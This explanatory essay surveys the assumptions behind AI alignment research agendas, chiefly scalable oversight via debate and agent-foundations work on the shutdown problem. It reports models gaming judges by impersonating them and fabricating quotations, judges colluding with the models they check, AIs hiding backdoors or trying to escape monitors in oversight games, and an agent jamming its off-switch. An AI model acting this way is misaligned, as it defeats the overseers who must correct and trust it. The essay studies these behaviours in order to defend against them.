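# What AI alignment research agendas assume about how advanced AI will arrive

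## The picture of the future inside a research agenda

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend, including when the systems are more capable than the people who oversee them. Nobody has yet built the systems that worry alignment researchers most, so the researchers work on stand-ins: today's language models, mathematical idealisations of an agent, or scenarios they try to reason through. How useful a stand-in is depends on what the future systems will be like and how much time people will have to respond once they appear.

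A research agenda is a programme of work with its own central problem, methods and account of why success would help. There are many agendas, and *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, a catalogue of the field, contains some 800 links. Four matter most for what follows. Scalable oversight uses AI assistance to help people supervise systems whose work they could not check alone. Agent foundations is mathematical theory about how any goal-directed reasoner behaves. Interpretability is the attempt to read what goes on inside a neural network. Control is the attempt to get useful work safely out of an AI that may be hostile.

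Each alignment research agenda is based on a future image, a picture of how advanced AI arrives: what kind of system it is, how fast it improves, how much warning people get and who can act. Researchers often hold such an image without stating it.

### Images, threat models and forecasts

A threat model is an account of how AI would come to cause a catastrophe. In *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, Shah divides it into a development model, which describes how people get to powerful AI, and a risk model, which describes how that AI leads to disaster. The division is useful because many threat models lack one half. According to one old risk model, an AI that maximises a utility function (a numerical score for outcomes) will seek power, survival and resources, because these help with almost any score. This suggests remedies, such as building systems that maximise only mildly,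 but without an account of how anyone would come to build a maximiser, nobody can judge how likely the danger is. Someone who expects powerful AI to grow out of language models may have a plausible development model but no risk model, and so no definite problem to fix. Shah also asks that both halves concern the same AI. Researchers can easily miss this by worrying about a maximiser while experimenting on a chatbot.

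The development model is the core of a future image, which also includes speed, warning and actors. A theory of change explains how a piece of research would lead to a better outcome, including who would use the result, on which system, and when. It also depends on the future image. For example, a technique that needs five years of refinement has no theory of change if the dangerous system is two years away.

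None of these is a forecast, which puts a probability on an event and which people can later check. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* contains both a threat model and a forecast. According to the summary in *Threat Model Literature Review*, which DeepMind's alignment team published in November 2022, Carlsmith split the case for catastrophe into six claims, put a probability on each and arrived at about 5% by 2070. The six claims make up the threat model, and a reader can accept its story while thinking the 5% forecast is far too high or too low.

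A researcher can even work from a picture of the future that they think is improbable. *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) reports interviews with 17 AI safety experts for the research organisation FAR AI. Two of them wanted the field to concentrate on human-level AI coming out of the current paradigm, meaning large neural networks that learn from a great deal of data and computation, however likely that was, because people can study today's language models but not a system from some unknown future paradigm. So a person's project is poor evidence of what they expect to happen. The field as a whole can also divide its work among several possibilities, and Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind has argued for such a portfolio.

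### Where the images differ

The most obvious dimension is how closely advanced AI will resemble present systems. McLean asked whether the first human-level AI, defined as one that does roughly all economically valuable cognitive tasks more cheaply than a person, would be a scaled-up language model with some tweaks. Seven people said roughly yes and four said roughly no. The interviews ran from March 2023 to February 2024, when everyone had GPT-4 in mind, and some of the doubts were about relying on the leading model of the time as a guide. Daniel Filan noted that people had recently expected general intelligence to look like AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, because it was the exciting result of its day. Adam Gleave thought that training data might run out. Still, three of the four people who discussed whether the AI would be a neural network at all expected some kind of neural network,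 so even an AI that isn't a scaled-up language model could be fairly similar to present systems.

Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond any human, and people call it fast or slow by how long it takes. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano have long disputed its speed in public. Four of McLean's interviewees thought a "hard" takeoff likely and one thought it unlikely, but the durations they had in mind varied widely. David Krueger found it highly plausible that the world would go from disruptive but manageable AI to out-of-control superhuman systems in under a month. Ajeya Cotra expected the transition to take between several months and a couple of years. The difference matters greatly for planning research, because a month is hardly enough to run and interpret one serious experiment, while two years might be enough for a whole programme.

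Another part of this picture is the window, the period in which AI is capable enough to do valuable research but not yet able to overpower people. *AI for AI safety* (Carlsmith, 2025) describes a closely related "sweet spot", in which AI systems could greatly improve humanity's ability to handle AI safely but could not yet disempower humanity, given the countermeasures in place. The window therefore depends partly on what people do, since better countermeasures keep it open longer. Slow takeoff does not guarantee a window, because AI could learn to break out of a data centre before it learns to do good alignment research. Carlsmith thinks it is unclear whether people will get to benefit from such a period, and is even more doubtful that it would last.

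Pictures of the future also differ in how visible the warning signs will be. A slow takeoff seems likely to give plenty of warning, because flaws would show up in weaker systems while mistakes still did little harm. Some researchers deny this because training on human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to earn high ratings, rewards whatever looks good to the rater, even if it has a well-hidden flaw. Companies then fix only the flaws their customers notice. On this view, AI could improve gradually for many years without the risk of a takeover becoming any more obvious. Others reply that people do notice, since many users worked out from experience that Facebook's news feed was designed to get their clicks. That example doesn't clearly support either side, because user pressure gets a company to change the metric people complain about but does nothing about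 harms that nobody has traced to the feed. Both positions are compatible with a slow takeoff, so a picture that specifies only speed leaves open how much warning there will be.

The last dimension is who does the safety work. If AI capabilities jump suddenly, few people outside the field will see a reason to prepare, and those already worried about catastrophe will do most of the relevant research. If powerful but not yet dangerous AI spends years in commercial use, companies will meet many alignment problems as ordinary product defects and pay people to fix them. Those worried about catastrophe will then have to guess which problems industry will leave unsolved. People disagree about how much industry would contribute. Engineers could, for example, make a self-driving car behave well with many ad hoc patches that wouldn't help with the next kind of system.

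A commenter on Carlsmith's essay objected that its categories sort the things people currently say about the problem, and that future AI systems need not divide along the same lines. Carlsmith granted the risk and defended simplification as a trade-off against subtlety. The objection applies to any list like this, including the five dimensions here. "Likeness to present systems" in particular combines properties that can vary separately. An AI could have the architecture of a current language model and also a lasting memory, and the memory might undo its training.

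### How an assumption hides

In April 2022 one alignment researcher reported having pictured fast takeoff all along without noticing, and having misunderstood colleagues as a result. The misunderstandings concerned proposals such as debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a human judges. Someone who pictures fast takeoff sees such a proposal as an invention that nobody outside the field would have found, and asks whether it solves the problem. If takeoff is pictured as slow, developers will already be using their current models for all sorts of work, so they can be expected to use them to help check the next ones, and setting two models against each other is not a hard idea to have. On this view the research is closer to futurism, because it systematically studies how far the obvious methods work and where they fail. A reader who takes such a study for an invention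 will find it unoriginal and overlook what it shows about those methods.

Oddly, the misreadings continued after the researcher had mostly come round to slow takeoff. Asking people what they believe will therefore not always reveal what they assume. In a survey, the researcher would have said that takeoff would be slow, while still using the old picture to judge what counted as a contribution.

Whole styles of research can carry an assumption in the same way. Most alignment research is either experiment on present systems or theory about idealised agents. One writer argued in 2026 that experimenters tacitly assume the AI that matters will be like current AI, while theorists tacitly assume that nobody can know its form, so only the fully general problem is safe to work on. The writer recommends instead predicting the first systems capable of taking over and studying those, and gives a 50–90%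 chance that they will be language models with added memory, self-monitoring and planning. Such a specific prediction makes the assumption explicit, but it is easy to get wrong. The writer concedes that an earlier version, from 2023, was largely mistaken about how soon such additions would become useful and in what order.

This seems too strong as a claim about what researchers believe. McLean's two interviewees would study language models whether or not they expected these models to lead to human-level AI. Evan Hubinger, defending the older theoretical work, told McLean that it was the best anyone could do when no highly capable general-purpose models existed to experiment on. His reason concerns the available tools and requires no view on whether the form of future AI is knowable. The argument holds up better as a claim about what the work depends on, because experiments on language models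 lose much of their value if advanced AI turns out to be nothing like a language model, whatever the experimenter believed.

### The negation test

A simple way to look for this kind of dependence comes from military planning. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) was written for the US Army at the research institute RAND, just after the Soviet collapse had upset long-range plans. It defines an assumption as important if negating it would lead to significant changes in the plan, regardless of how likely the assumption is to be true.

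The RAND team tried this on a draft of future Army doctrine. The draft assumed that the Army would fight alongside the forces of other nations. This assumption was unimportant in the sense that the doctrine would stand as written if the Army fought alone, even though the Army had spent a great deal of money preparing for joint action with allies. The draft also assumed that American long-range weapons would be effective, and the doctrine would be in serious trouble if they weren't. The team and the doctrine's writers settled on a list of 23 assumptions, 15 explicit and eight implicit. Of the nine examples the team printed, only implicit ones arguably passed the test. Nine examples prove very little, but this is what one would expect if planners write down the assumptions they have already thought about and prepared for.

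For alignment research, the test is whether the work would still be worth doing if the assumption were false. Fast takeoff, for example, is often a hidden assumption. If takeoff is slow, inventing the simple version of a technique that companies would invent anyway is no longer worth much. Other work keeps its value. Some research takes calendar time no matter how many people join later, so it still helps to start early. A proof that current methods cannot produce safe AI, if one existed, would be far more useful now than in five years at any speed of takeoff. How much the work depends on the assumption is therefore a matter of degree, and it can differ between two projects in the same agenda.

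An assumption can pass this test without being a cause for worry. Every plan depends on the sun rising tomorrow, but nobody needs to prepare for the possibility that it won't. In *Assumption-Based Planning*, a 2002 book with the same title as the report, Dewar therefore looks for assumptions that are both "load-bearing" and vulnerable, meaning that a plausible event within the planning period would overturn them. In the book's example, someone planning a romantic dinner at a seafood restaurant worries about the weather and the table but never considers that the guest may be allergic to fish. Dewar also describes how explicit assumptions become hidden. After a plan succeeds, its assumptions become part of the organisation's routines, and eventually nobody can challenge them because everybody shares them. A young researcher who joins a team working on language models may well inherit a picture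 of future AI in this way.

The method has no track record in the strict sense. The RAND team admitted that nothing done in the short term could prove that a planning method works, and pointed instead to planners who found it useful. The method is also harder to apply to research than to an army. A general can say fairly directly whether a doctrine would change, but an alignment researcher has to estimate how valuable a result would be in a different future, when its value in the expected future is already unclear.

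### Earlier attempts at a map

*Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (2019) ends with a request that research agendas state which problem they address and what must be true for them to succeed. Later that year two researchers, one of them Shah, drew a diagram of about fifteen hypotheses that divided the field. They were looking for cruxes, claims that would change a person's conclusion if that person changed their mind about them. One is whether the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system at least as good as any human at nearly all economically relevant cognitive tasks, will behave like a single agent with a goal. Another is whether current machine learning methods will scale to AGI. Arrows show which answers favour which approaches, as loose evidence rather than logical implication.

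The diagram separates a sudden jump *to* AGI from a sudden jump *after* it, which discussions of "fast takeoff" often conflate. It also shows two reasons a person may choose foundational theory: they doubt that current methods will scale, or they think alignment needs deep new insight into intelligence even if current methods do scale. So one cannot infer a single picture of the future from an agenda, and the negation test has to be applied to each person, or at least to each argument.

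In 2022, DeepMind's team reviewed ten threat models, asking how much each would help in choosing research projects. They criticised Carlsmith's report for not explaining how the dangerous systems would be developed, which they thought made it hard to derive concrete research questions. They praised a threat model by Cotra for being very clear about its assumptions: companies race, training a model on human feedback across many tasks scales all the way to transformative AI, and companies take only the most basic precautions. But the team acknowledged that a threat model tied to one way of building AI goes out of date when the methods change. Shah's own entry treats any training method as a search through possible programs, so it still applies after most changes of method, but its vagueness makes it harder to judge how likely the danger is with today's technology. *Cheat sheet of AI X-risk*,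 from June 2023, calls DeepMind's classification of the threat models inadequate because it blurs the technical causes of misalignment in some of them.

DeepMind's team thought that alignment researchers may agree more than their arguments suggest. McLean had nearly the opposite impression, that the field is more split than an outsider would guess. Both can be right, because the DeepMind team compared accounts of how misaligned AI does harm, many of which share the same steps, while McLean also asked how AI will arrive and what to do about it. Even in McLean's interviews, seven people accepted some version of the story in which a misaligned AI takes over and two rejected it, a wider margin than on whether human-level AI would be a scaled-up language model.

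These numbers are small, and McLean warns against relying on them. Not every topic came up in every interview, so seven is a minimum. McLean also chose people partly for diversity of opinion, which would exaggerate any split. Nobody was available from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the organisation most associated with agent foundations, and the sample included no one else with similar views. The interviews are therefore weakest on the picture of AI that differs most from today's systems.

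## Scalable oversight: progress in steps small enough to supervise

Of the four agendas, scalable oversight assumes advanced AI that most resembles present systems. Developers already train language models on human ratings, which are useful as long as the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. Once the model is better at the task than its raters, AI has to do part of the checking.

Google DeepMind's safety team calls this "amplified oversight". *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets the target as feedback as good as a person would give if they understood all of the AI's reasons for an answer and could reflect on it without limit. One of the paper's examples is a legal contract of several thousand pages. Even expert lawyers would need a very long time to check that the text does what the client wants. But if a second AI finds a possible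 flaw, points to the relevant lines and explains what is wrong with them, a lawyer can quickly judge whether it is right.

### How a debate works

The second AI can also be wrong or dishonest, so someone has to check its criticism. Debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, lets the AI being criticized reply. In a typical version, one copy of a model answers a question and a second copy argues that the answer is wrong. They take turns for a fixed number of rounds, and each can attack anything the other has said. A weaker judge, human or AI, then reads the exchange and picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, and training makes the winning behavior more likely. After many debates, the model should learn to argue honestly, as long as honesty is the best way to win.

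The scheme works only if, as Shah and colleagues put it, avoiding getting caught in a lie is harder than refuting one. Complexity theory, which sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them, gives some grounds for hope. A judge with a realistic amount of computing time can check a written-out solution to any problem in the class NP. If two debaters play perfectly, the same judge can decide any problem in PSPACE, a class that researchers believe is much larger. The judge follows only one line of argument through a tree of possible arguments far too big to read, and the debaters, who can see the whole tree, steer towards the point where a false claim fails.

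A dishonest debater can still win by asserting something in one branch of the argument and denying it in another, depending on where the attack comes. Cross-examination blocks this by letting a debater wipe the opponent's memory of the debate so far, ask a direct question and hold the opponent to the answer. A harder problem is the obfuscated argument, in which a debater breaks a false claim into many smaller claims, only one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The honest debater can then only guess where the error is, and has nothing to show the judge. Later versions of debate are designed to reduce this risk, but in April 2025 DeepMind's team still considered it an open problem.

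In the theory of debate, the debaters can be enormously more powerful than the judge. The expectation of a modest gap between them therefore comes from practice, where debaters don't play perfectly and judges make systematic mistakes.

### Training a model to debate

In the first debate experiments on reading comprehension, people did the arguing. Many later experiments used models that were told to argue but not trained to win. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to win debates about competition-style mathematics problems. The model was in the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed throughout. The team chose this pair to imitate one generation of AI supervising the next. They kept the correct answers out of the training and used them only to measure how often the model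 fooled the judge.

In the baseline, the model wrote a solution, the judge voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct, and the model's reward was the share of favourable votes. The model soon learned to fool the judge. By 30% of the way through training, it was inserting text that impersonated the judge or a critic about 90% of the time. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. In the debate version, a second copy of the model wrote a critique before the vote and was rewarded with the share of unfavourable votes. The judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy stayed close to its peak.

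That peak was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for the baseline and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The gain of about two percentage points is small. The stability matters more, because without an answer key nobody can tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

In early runs, however, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, because the judge favored length. The team had to limit critiques to 150 words, and they think debate training will probably teach players to fool the judge by default unless something restrains them. When they weakened the judge further, the critic routinely made up quotations. Adding a rebuttal then brought accuracy nearly back to its level with the normal judge. So an extra round can make up for a somewhat wider gap between the judge and the players, at least in mathematics,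 where there is a definite right answer.

### A chain of overseers

Debate training of this kind covers only the gap between a judge and a somewhat stronger model. To supervise AI far beyond human level, DeepMind's team would use a chain of models, an approach they call bootstrapping. People align a first model, which then acts as the judge while they train a second, more capable one. The second judges the third, and so on.

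Suppose the chain has ten steps and each succeeds with probability 0.95. If the steps are independent and no later step can repair an earlier failure, the whole chain succeeds with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. Raising that to 0.90 would take about 0.99 at every step. If AI instead covers the same distance in three larger jumps, each jump must succeed with probability of about 0.84 to match the ten steps, since 0.84³ is also about 0.6. Each jump is about three times as long as a small step and can have about three times the risk of failure. Small steps are therefore safer only if the risk grows faster than the length of the jump.

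These numbers are made up, and independence is a generous assumption. If a judge has a blind spot, its successor may well inherit it, though a more capable later model might find a fault that its predecessors missed.

### How success falls as the gap grows

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how the risk depends on the gap. They had language models play four games, each between an overseer and an opponent trying to defeat oversight. In Debate, a judge had to pick the right side after three rounds of argument. In Mafia, five villagers had to identify a secret killer among them. In Backdoor Code, one model hid a malfunction in a program and another inspected the code. In Wargames, an AI at a fictional company tried to escape while a monitor tried to stop it. A third model narrated events and decided who won.

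The team played the models against each other in all pairings and turned the results into Elo ratings, the system used in chess, in which a player 400 points behind can expect to win about one game in eleven. They then compared each model's skill in the two roles with its general ability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard.

They also worked out what this means for a chain. Divide a total gap in general ability of $G$ points into $n$ equal steps. Suppose that skill in the game rises point for point with general ability on both sides, and that an overseer has an advantage of $A$ points over an opponent of equal general ability. The chain then holds with probability

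$$P(n) = \left(1 + 10^{(G/n - A)/400}\right)^{-n}$$

If $G$ and $A$ are both 1,000, a single leap succeeds half the time, while six steps succeed about 95% of the time. If $A$ is zero, each step succeeds less than half the time however short it is. Ten steps in a row would all succeed less than once in a thousand attempts, so a single leap is the best option, though it will probably fail too. Small steps help a lot, but only if overseeing is easier than deceiving when both sides are equally able. Debate depends on a similar condition, that lies are easier to refute than to defend.

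For a total gap of 400 points, Engels and colleagues estimated success rates of 51.7% in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames, even with the best number of steps. The rates fall further for stronger opponents. Debate has a much higher baseline than the other games, because a judge who tosses a coin would be right 50% of the time, whereas random play almost never wins the others.

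These figures are rough. The team calculated them from lines fitted to single games and never ran a chain. Their models spanned only 274 points on Chatbot Arena, so a gap of 400 is wider than any they observed. The opponents were deceptive only because a prompt told them to be. The slopes of the lines are perhaps more informative than the success rates. In Debate, better models were better judges but no better at misleading a judge. In Backdoor Code, ability helped the attacker more than the inspector, mainly because stronger models produced working backdoors more often, though those backdoors were no harder to spot.

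The gap between judge and model may not be the right thing to measure. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained very small models on school mathematics against fixed AI judges. One judge was about fifteen times the size of the model it was judging, yet the share of the model's wrong answers it accepted still rose from 16% to 47%. Across twelve pairings, judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones tended to be fooled less (a rank correlation of −0.69). The correlation with the gap was weaker and may be zero. Twelve pairings were too few to separate the two explanations, and in all but one the judge was at least as large as the model, whereas a chain has to work when the judge is the smaller of the two. But if Wang is right, every judge in the chain has to be good in absolute terms, as well as close in ability to the model it judges.

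A gap can also be too small for debate to help. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairs of models on programming problems and logic puzzles. Compared with letting one AI argue for its own answer, adding a critic improved the judge's verdicts in three pairs and made no difference in the other two. It helped where the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just repeating them. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but it is plausible that the critic has to know something the judge doesn't, and that the judge has to be able to verify it. However, *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) found that critiques from a weaker model can improve a stronger one as long as they aren't misleading.

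People and AI judges also seem to respond differently to debate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known scientific and technological developments, and led about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 41.3% to 57.6%, while hearing from a single AI advocate did not help. Results for AI judges were mixed. In one setting, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be chance. Good results with human judges therefore can't be assumed to carry over to a chain in which AI does the judging. The difference doesn't make people the better judges, since they finished only a little above chance and the AI judges had much less room to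 improve.

### Trusting the judge

All of this assumes that the judge is honest but fallible. One reader of DeepMind's plan objected that this is a reasonable assumption about a human judge but a wild one about an AI. Nobody has a fully aligned model to start the chain, and the reader expected each model to be no better aligned than the one before it, and probably worse.

A member of DeepMind's team replied that alignment could either improve or decay along the chain. A more capable judge is better at finding the situations in which its successor would misbehave, and developers can then train the successor on those situations. The reply shows only that decay isn't inevitable, and it assumes that the first judge is already trying to do the job well.

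The plan also covers a misaligned judge. The main danger then is collusion, where the judge deliberately lets the other model's bad behaviour pass. Shah and colleagues point out that the judge would have to do this very reliably, because flagging even half of the cases would probably be enough to train the behaviour away or expose the model. Developers can therefore test a judge by slightly altering real outputs to contain a failure and seeing whether the judge reports it. The test doesn't work if the two models can agree on a signal that marks the real cases, so the team suggests paraphrasing outputs and removing irrelevant details before the judge sees them. They would also prefer judges too weak to collude.

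This seems a good answer to collusion over failures that people know how to construct, but it helps less with failures nobody has thought of. It also does not rescue the chain if a model in it turns out to be misaligned. DeepMind's plan has two lines of defence, one that trains the model to be aligned and one that limits the damage if the training fails. The team says only the first supports bootstrapping. An aligned model will try its best to align its successor, but a misaligned model that developers have merely kept from causing a catastrophe may not, and its research may be hard to check.

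### DeepMind's five assumptions

In its strongest form, scalable oversight assumes that each new system will be only modestly more capable than whatever supervises it, that progress will be continuous enough for such a supervisor always to exist, and that systems will learn from feedback as today's do. Shah and colleagues are unusual in openly stating their five assumptions and what each implies for their research.

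The first assumption is that the current paradigm continues. The plan defines this broadly as using more and more computation and data for learning and search, together with better algorithms, and it includes AI agents and tools. Because such systems learn from a signal of what is good and bad, the research has to supply an accurate signal, which is why amplified oversight is central to the plan.

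The team names two developments that would falsify this assumption. Progress within the current paradigm could stall before AI becomes capable of severe harm, or a new paradigm could replace it. If progress stalls, much of their research becomes less relevant, but the danger is also smaller, so they consider this a fairly mild way for the plan to fail. A new paradigm would be worse, since many of their plans would no longer be appropriate and they would have to rethink their approach from scratch. They consider this unlikely in the near future because the current paradigm has most of the investment and expertise, and they know of no competitor that comes close. Their examples of a new paradigm are emulations of human minds and AI that makes very little use of learning.

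Their second assumption is that AI will keep improving past the level of the most capable people. Human supervisors will therefore need help from AI, and the team expects AI to eventually do the vast majority of the intellectual work in AI safety.

The third is about timelines. The team is very uncertain when AI will match at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, but finds it plausible by 2030. They therefore want an "anytime" approach, made up of measures a developer could add to its existing training methods at short notice. They leave slower work such as agent foundations out of the plan, though they think it is worth funding.

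Fourth, AI that does research could speed up AI progress, which could produce AI that is better at research. In the team's simple model, which holds computing hardware fixed, growth explodes if a measure of the returns to research is above 1. The team cites an estimate of 0.83 for computer chess and estimates somewhat above 1 for several other kinds of software, but none is precise enough to settle whether growth would explode. It concludes that safety research must also be ready to use AI to speed up.

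The last assumption, approximate continuity, is that general capabilities will not jump by a large amount when computation, data and research effort grow gradually. The team bases this on how rare such jumps have been in past technology and in AI so far. The assumption allows for surprises that are not too large, too frequent or too general. For example, a model might suddenly get much better at one narrow task while its other weaknesses still limit what it can do. Continuity is defined relative to inputs, so AI could improve extremely fast in calendar time and still be continuous if the inputs grew just as fast. Continuity lets the team test its methods as it goes and prepare for the next few increases in scale instead of for arbitrarily powerful AI.

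It also lets them defer some risks. They defer superintelligence because it would probably have capabilities that nobody can yet foresee, and because they expect automated researchers to have taken over from human ones before it arrives. In effect, they leave the problem to those automated researchers. They also defer AI that edits its own weights, the numbers a neural network learns in training, because they expect that AI will do research in much the same way as people for the foreseeable future.

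The third deferred risk is goal drift, in which a model learns so much while running that its goals change and its earlier training no longer holds. The team thought models were too poor at learning on the spot for this to be a near-term concern, and pointed to the ARC-AGI puzzles, which were designed to be easy for people and hard for AI. That evidence is now out of date, because the two strongest models that Elasky and colleagues used in 2026 each solved over 60% of 120 puzzles from the later ARC-AGI-2. Solving puzzles is very different from changing goals, but the team did say they would need to keep watching how well models learn on the spot.

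### If the assumptions are false

The negation test gives different results for the five assumptions. If powerful AI were certain to be decades away, DeepMind would have reason to put more money into slower, more fundamental work, but debate would still be useful. Debate would also still be useful if progress were steady rather than accelerating, and automating safety research would only become less urgent. If AI stopped at the human level, ordinary human ratings would be enough in many more cases, and debate would mostly save raters time.

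Scalable oversight depends most on progress being continuous. Shah and colleagues imagine a single step from current chatbots to an AI that makes all human economic activity obsolete, and say that they would very likely have failed to foresee some major problem. With no intermediate systems to help supervise the new AI, the only judges would be people and chatbots. The theorems about debate would still be true, because they allow for a huge gap in ability between debaters and judge, but they assume perfect players, while training produces whatever beats the actual judge. Fast progress is much less of a threat than a jump. Oversight could survive a takeoff of a few months if every generation still had a trustworthy predecessor to supervise it and supervision sped up to match.

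The result for the first assumption is less clear, because "current paradigm" covers so much. A language model with a lasting memory would still belong to it, but if that memory undid the model's training, a good judge during training would not have protected anyone. Scalable oversight therefore needs a more specific assumption, that the behaviour instilled by training will last. DeepMind's plan mentions this only as goal drift, one of the risks left for later.

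## Agent foundations: a system unlike today's and no second chance

Scalable oversight relies on each new AI being close enough to its predecessor for the predecessor to supervise it. Agent foundations researchers doubt that this will hold when it matters most, so they look for facts that are true of every agent capable enough to be dangerous, whoever builds it and however they train it.

An agent in this sense has beliefs about the world, ranks possible outcomes and picks the action it expects to turn out best. Textbook decision theory places such an agent outside the world, with unlimited time to think. A real AI would be part of the world it reasons about. It would have to guess at mathematics it hadn't had time to work out, and decide whether to trust a successor smarter than itself. The field has some results on these problems, such as logical induction, a method for giving sensible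 probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. To explain the motive for this work, Gillen argues in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* (2026) that most engineers can reason precisely about situations nobody has tried yet, but AI developers can't do this for a superintelligence that has learned a great deal, modified itself and dealt with other agents.

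### An agent that can be switched off

One of the field's oldest problems is how to design an AI that lets people switch it off. In 2015 Nate Soares and colleagues asked for "corrigible" agents, which tolerate correction, don't deceive their programmers, tend to repair broken safety measures, and keep these properties as they change. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) reduces the task to designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently.

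Suppose an AI earns one unit of whatever it values on each day it runs, and nothing once it is off. It is a little impatient, so a unit tomorrow counts for 0.9 of a unit today. If it runs forever it can expect 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which adds up to 10 units. Its operators may press the button before it starts. The chance of a press is 50% if the AI leaves the button alone and 10% if it jams the button. Write $u$ for the value of running, $s$ for the value of being off and $q$ for the chance of a press. The AI then expects

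$$V = (1-q)\,u + q\,s$$

Jamming the button raises this by 0.4 × (*u* − *s*), or 4 units. So the AI will jam the button whenever doing so loses it less than 4 units elsewhere, even though nobody gave it a goal of surviving.

An obvious fix is to reward the AI for being shut down. A reward of exactly 10 units makes it indifferent, but at 9 units it still jams the button, and at 11 it presses the button itself if it can. The right reward also changes with the AI's prospects. If it finds a way to earn two units a day, 10 is far too little. A more patient AI also has more at stake. If it values tomorrow's unit at 0.99 of today's, running forever is worth 100 units and jamming the button is worth 40. *The Law of Stop* (2026) describes this as a trade-off, because patience also helps make an agent useful.

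Thornley's first theorem reaches the same conclusion without any numbers. It assumes six conditions on the agent's preferences, including that they are transitive (if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C) and that the agent cares about tampering with the button only for its results. An agent that meets all six and prefers its prospects with the button unpressed will reliably try to prevent the press. If it prefers its prospects after a press, it will try to cause one.

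Most proposed solutions give up something that seemed harmless. Thornley (2025) suggests agents that have preferences only between histories of the same length. Such an agent compares one two-day future with another, but never a two-day future with a five-day one, so it has no reason to sacrifice anything for a longer life. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) reports that Cullen and colleagues trained small agents this way in grid worlds, where an agent collects coins and can step on a button to prolong the game. The agents learned to collect nearly as many coins as possible for each length of game, and to choose almost at random between lengths. They therefore miss coins, because they prolong the game only about half the time, however many coins a longer game would offer. A commenter on Thornley's post *The Shutdown Problem* pointed out that such an agent must also plan seriously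 for bizarre cases, such as people watching it behave terribly and leaving it running.

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) proposes an AI whose main goal is to be shut down and whose second goal is to do useful work. The AI would work while it is too weak to reach its off switch, and would turn itself off if it became strong enough to break out. However, it might do so by blowing up the world, or it might first release other powerful AIs to make sure that it stays off.

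Thorstad's more basic objection is that the theorem describes what an agent prefers before anyone has asked it to stop. A request to stop is evidence that something is wrong, so an AI that cares about people would expect worse results from carrying on. Thorstad's dog would rather eat what it has found on a walk, but drops it when told to. The theorem leads to a catastrophe only if we also assume that the AI cares so little about people that it carries on after an emphatic warning. This seems right. The shutdown problem is hardest for an AI that already has the wrong goals, so anyone who worries about it needs a separate reason to expect wrong goals.

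### MIRI's argument, premise by premise

*The Problem*, an August 2025 essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) written mainly by Rob Bensinger, offers such a reason. It assumes the strongest form of the agent foundations view, in which sufficiently capable AI comes to behave like an ideal agent however developers built it, and the methods that kept weaker AI under control stop working. On this view, alignment must be good enough the first time anyone runs an AI that could take over, because nobody will be able to correct a failure. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of human extinction above 90% unless governments step in soon.

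The argument starts from the claim that AI will not stop at human level and will probably pass it quickly. MIRI's main example is Go, where programs went from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest in about a year. But Go is a single game that a computer can play against itself millions of times, and general research ability might rise much more slowly. A commenter on *The Problem* objected that roughly human-level AI could exist for years before anything far beyond it, and a MIRI author accepted that the text needed a rewrite. These objections leave intact the claim that AI will eventually pass human level, but they cast doubt on the speed, which several later steps in the argument depend on.

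Next, MIRI argues that superintelligence, AI far better than the best people at nearly all intellectual tasks, will pursue goals tenaciously. To finish a long project, an AI must be good at getting round repeated obstacles and disposed to keep trying. The chess program Stockfish changes its plan whenever an opponent interferes, but it keeps playing to win. For an AI with a goal in the real world, a person reaching for the off switch is one more obstacle. Thorstad replies that staying switched on helps with most single goals, but an AI may have many goals at once, and respect for human wishes could be one of them. Steven Byrnes, who otherwise agrees with much of MIRI's outlook, makes a similar point in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025). Someone who sincerely wants to be a good friend puts all their ingenuity into being one, and doesn't treat friendship as a rule to get around. So whether a tenacious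 AI is hostile depends largely on which goals it has.

MIRI expects the system's goals to be wrong because developers train neural networks and can't write goals into them. Evolution selected our ancestors for having descendants, but people ended up with a taste for sugar and fat, which once went along with good nutrition and now leads them to buy junk food. Similarly, a tiger can be trained not to eat its keeper without coming to care whether the keeper lives.

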